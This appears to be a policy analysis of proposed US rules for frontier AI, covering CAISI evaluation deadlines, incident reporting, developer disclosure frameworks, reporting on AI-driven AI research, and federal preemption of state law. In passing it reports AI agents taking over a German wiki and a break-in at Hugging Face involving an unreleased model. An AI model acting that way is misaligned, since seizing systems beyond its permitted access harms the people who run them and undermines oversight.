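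In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would then bind only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up, because an agency that was too busy would in effect approve the model.

Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes one team six weeks, and developers may legally release a model after eight weeks even if its evaluation isn't finished. If five developers submit models on the same day, the teams will finish two evaluations in week six and no more before week eight, so the other three developers may release their models unevaluated. A developer could also time its submission for a busy month to avoid evaluation.

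Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold back a harmless model for months, and officials who disliked a company could delay its product without giving a reason. As a compromise, Khan suggests that a missed deadline lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example, a four-week extension would let the teams finish two more models by week twelve. The fifth would still go unevaluated, so Congress would also have to pay for more evaluators or limit the number of models that need a full test.

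Money might not be the main constraint on CAISI. Khan estimates that the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan implied about $100 million a year for the agency. Running the tests is fairly cheap, but CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for specialists and build secure facilities for classified work. Khan thinks that, with only about five frontier developers, it might be faster for the government to evaluate models itself than to create and certify a private industry of assessors.

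Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes after evaluating a model but could not stop its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, a model could not go on sale without approval. A shortage of evaluators would then delay products instead of weakening safety checks, so companies would have a strong interest in seeing the evaluators properly funded.

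Incident reporting is less vulnerable to missed deadlines, because a developer still has to file its report if the agency is short of staff, and an official can read it later. But an official who reads it late can't warn victims in time, so the shortage still causes harm that is harder to see.

### What developers plan to do themselves

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki and promised to have a framework for disclosing incidents ready within weeks. Three months later, it does not appear to have published the framework.

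A useful framework would define which events a company will disclose, which governments and victims it will tell, and which employees are responsible. It would also set a deadline that starts when staff first have good evidence of an event. OpenAI has already notified 100 outside organisations about its models' conduct, so it has some experience of deciding what affected parties need to know.

The legal force of OpenAI's disclosure rules may depend on where the company puts them. SB 53 lets California's Attorney General seek penalties if a large developer breaks its own published safety framework, so the state could enforce the disclosure rules if OpenAI included them in that framework. Rules in a separate policy on the company's website would be much harder to enforce under that clause, and OpenAI could rewrite them whenever they became inconvenient.

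The reporting rule in OpenAI's June blueprint was much weaker than the one it requested from California in August. The blueprint would have required reports of critical safety incidents involving "deployed models", a term that does not clearly cover the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in. Khan points out that a developer can't observe most incidents once it has let the public download a model's weights, and neither OpenAI proposal solves that problem.

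Anthropic circulated its own draft federal bill in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment. If it found the risk in the first week of a three-month assessment, it could wait until after the assessment ended to report it. The 72 hours should start when the evaluator identifies the risk.

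Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent legally than they are now. In response to the press coverage, Anthropic said the draft contained sensible policies it had advocated openly since June.

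The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Its task force has no statutory authority, and an audit reported only to the company does not replace a report to a public body.

### Reports on AI that builds AI

Several proposals would have developers disclose how much of their research AI now does. Moran's bill would require a report when a model showed that it could automate such research with serious consequences. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act would go further by letting officials limit this use of AI. Under the Act, CAISI could make developers set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow.

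Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, so officials would struggle to show that a company had passed a cap. Disclosure can begin sooner because companies can report some useful facts without such a measure. For example, a company can already count the changes to its training code that no human expert reviewed. Several years of these figures would also help officials decide where to set a cap.

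### Objections to compulsory reporting

Some members of Congress prefer a voluntary system. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, from House Science Committee Republicans, would have NIST, in consultation with CISA, run a voluntary programme and a national database for AI flaws. The bill would also support common definitions, which compulsory systems need too. A voluntary database could collect reports of minor flaws from many more people than a law aimed at a few developers. But it would be a poor substitute for compulsory reports of serious incidents, because the company with the most to hide could choose not to report.

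Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups made a similar argument in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They called the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward, but wrote that the companies decide how far these commitments go. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

Industry also worries that new duties will burden small companies. Khan agrees that audits and evaluations could be an added expense for a start-up building its first frontier model, but thinks this depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. The June draft excluded companies with less than $50 million in revenue. Moran's bill sets no such minimum, because a small company could build a dangerous model. A law could reasonably require the same incident notices from large and small companies but help the small ones pay for evaluations.

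### Should federal law replace state law?

Many companies want Congress to preempt state laws, or override them with a federal law. They argue that frontier AI is a national matter and that separate state rules make a company report the same incident several times. Under OpenAI's version, which it calls "reverse federalism," states develop compatible laws, Congress turns them into a national standard, and that standard replaces the state laws on the same risks. OpenAI also points out that only the federal government has classified intelligence and deep expertise in weapons, which officials may need to understand a report.

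Support for preemption in Congress has weakened during 2026. The Trump administration had tried to discourage state AI laws by withholding some broadband funding, but that effort stalled in the courts (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). A June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

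The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supported the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure but generally let states regulate how people use AI. Under that wording, California might have kept SB 53 but been unable to widen it after the Hugging Face break-in. By December, none of the three broad bills would have overridden stronger state laws. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as setting a minimum that states could exceed.

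Companies are right that duplicate reports waste time during an emergency, but Congress can solve this without preemption because all three states can already accept an equivalent federal rule. Supporters of preemption therefore need to show that stricter state duties would do harm beyond extra paperwork. Their case is stronger for shutdown orders than for reporting, because if California ordered a company to shut down a model, people in every other state might lose it too, whereas a report to the state would not harm them.

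The strongest objection to preemption is its timing. Khan warns that Congress could remove working state laws before federal officials had the methods and staff to replace them. Federal cyber-incident reporting shows how long that gap could last. If the 2022 law had cancelled state reporting duties on the day it passed, companies would have spent more than four years under neither the state nor the federal system. Congress could avoid this by letting state duties lapse only after the federal agency has shown that it is receiving reports, reading them and passing them to the states concerned.
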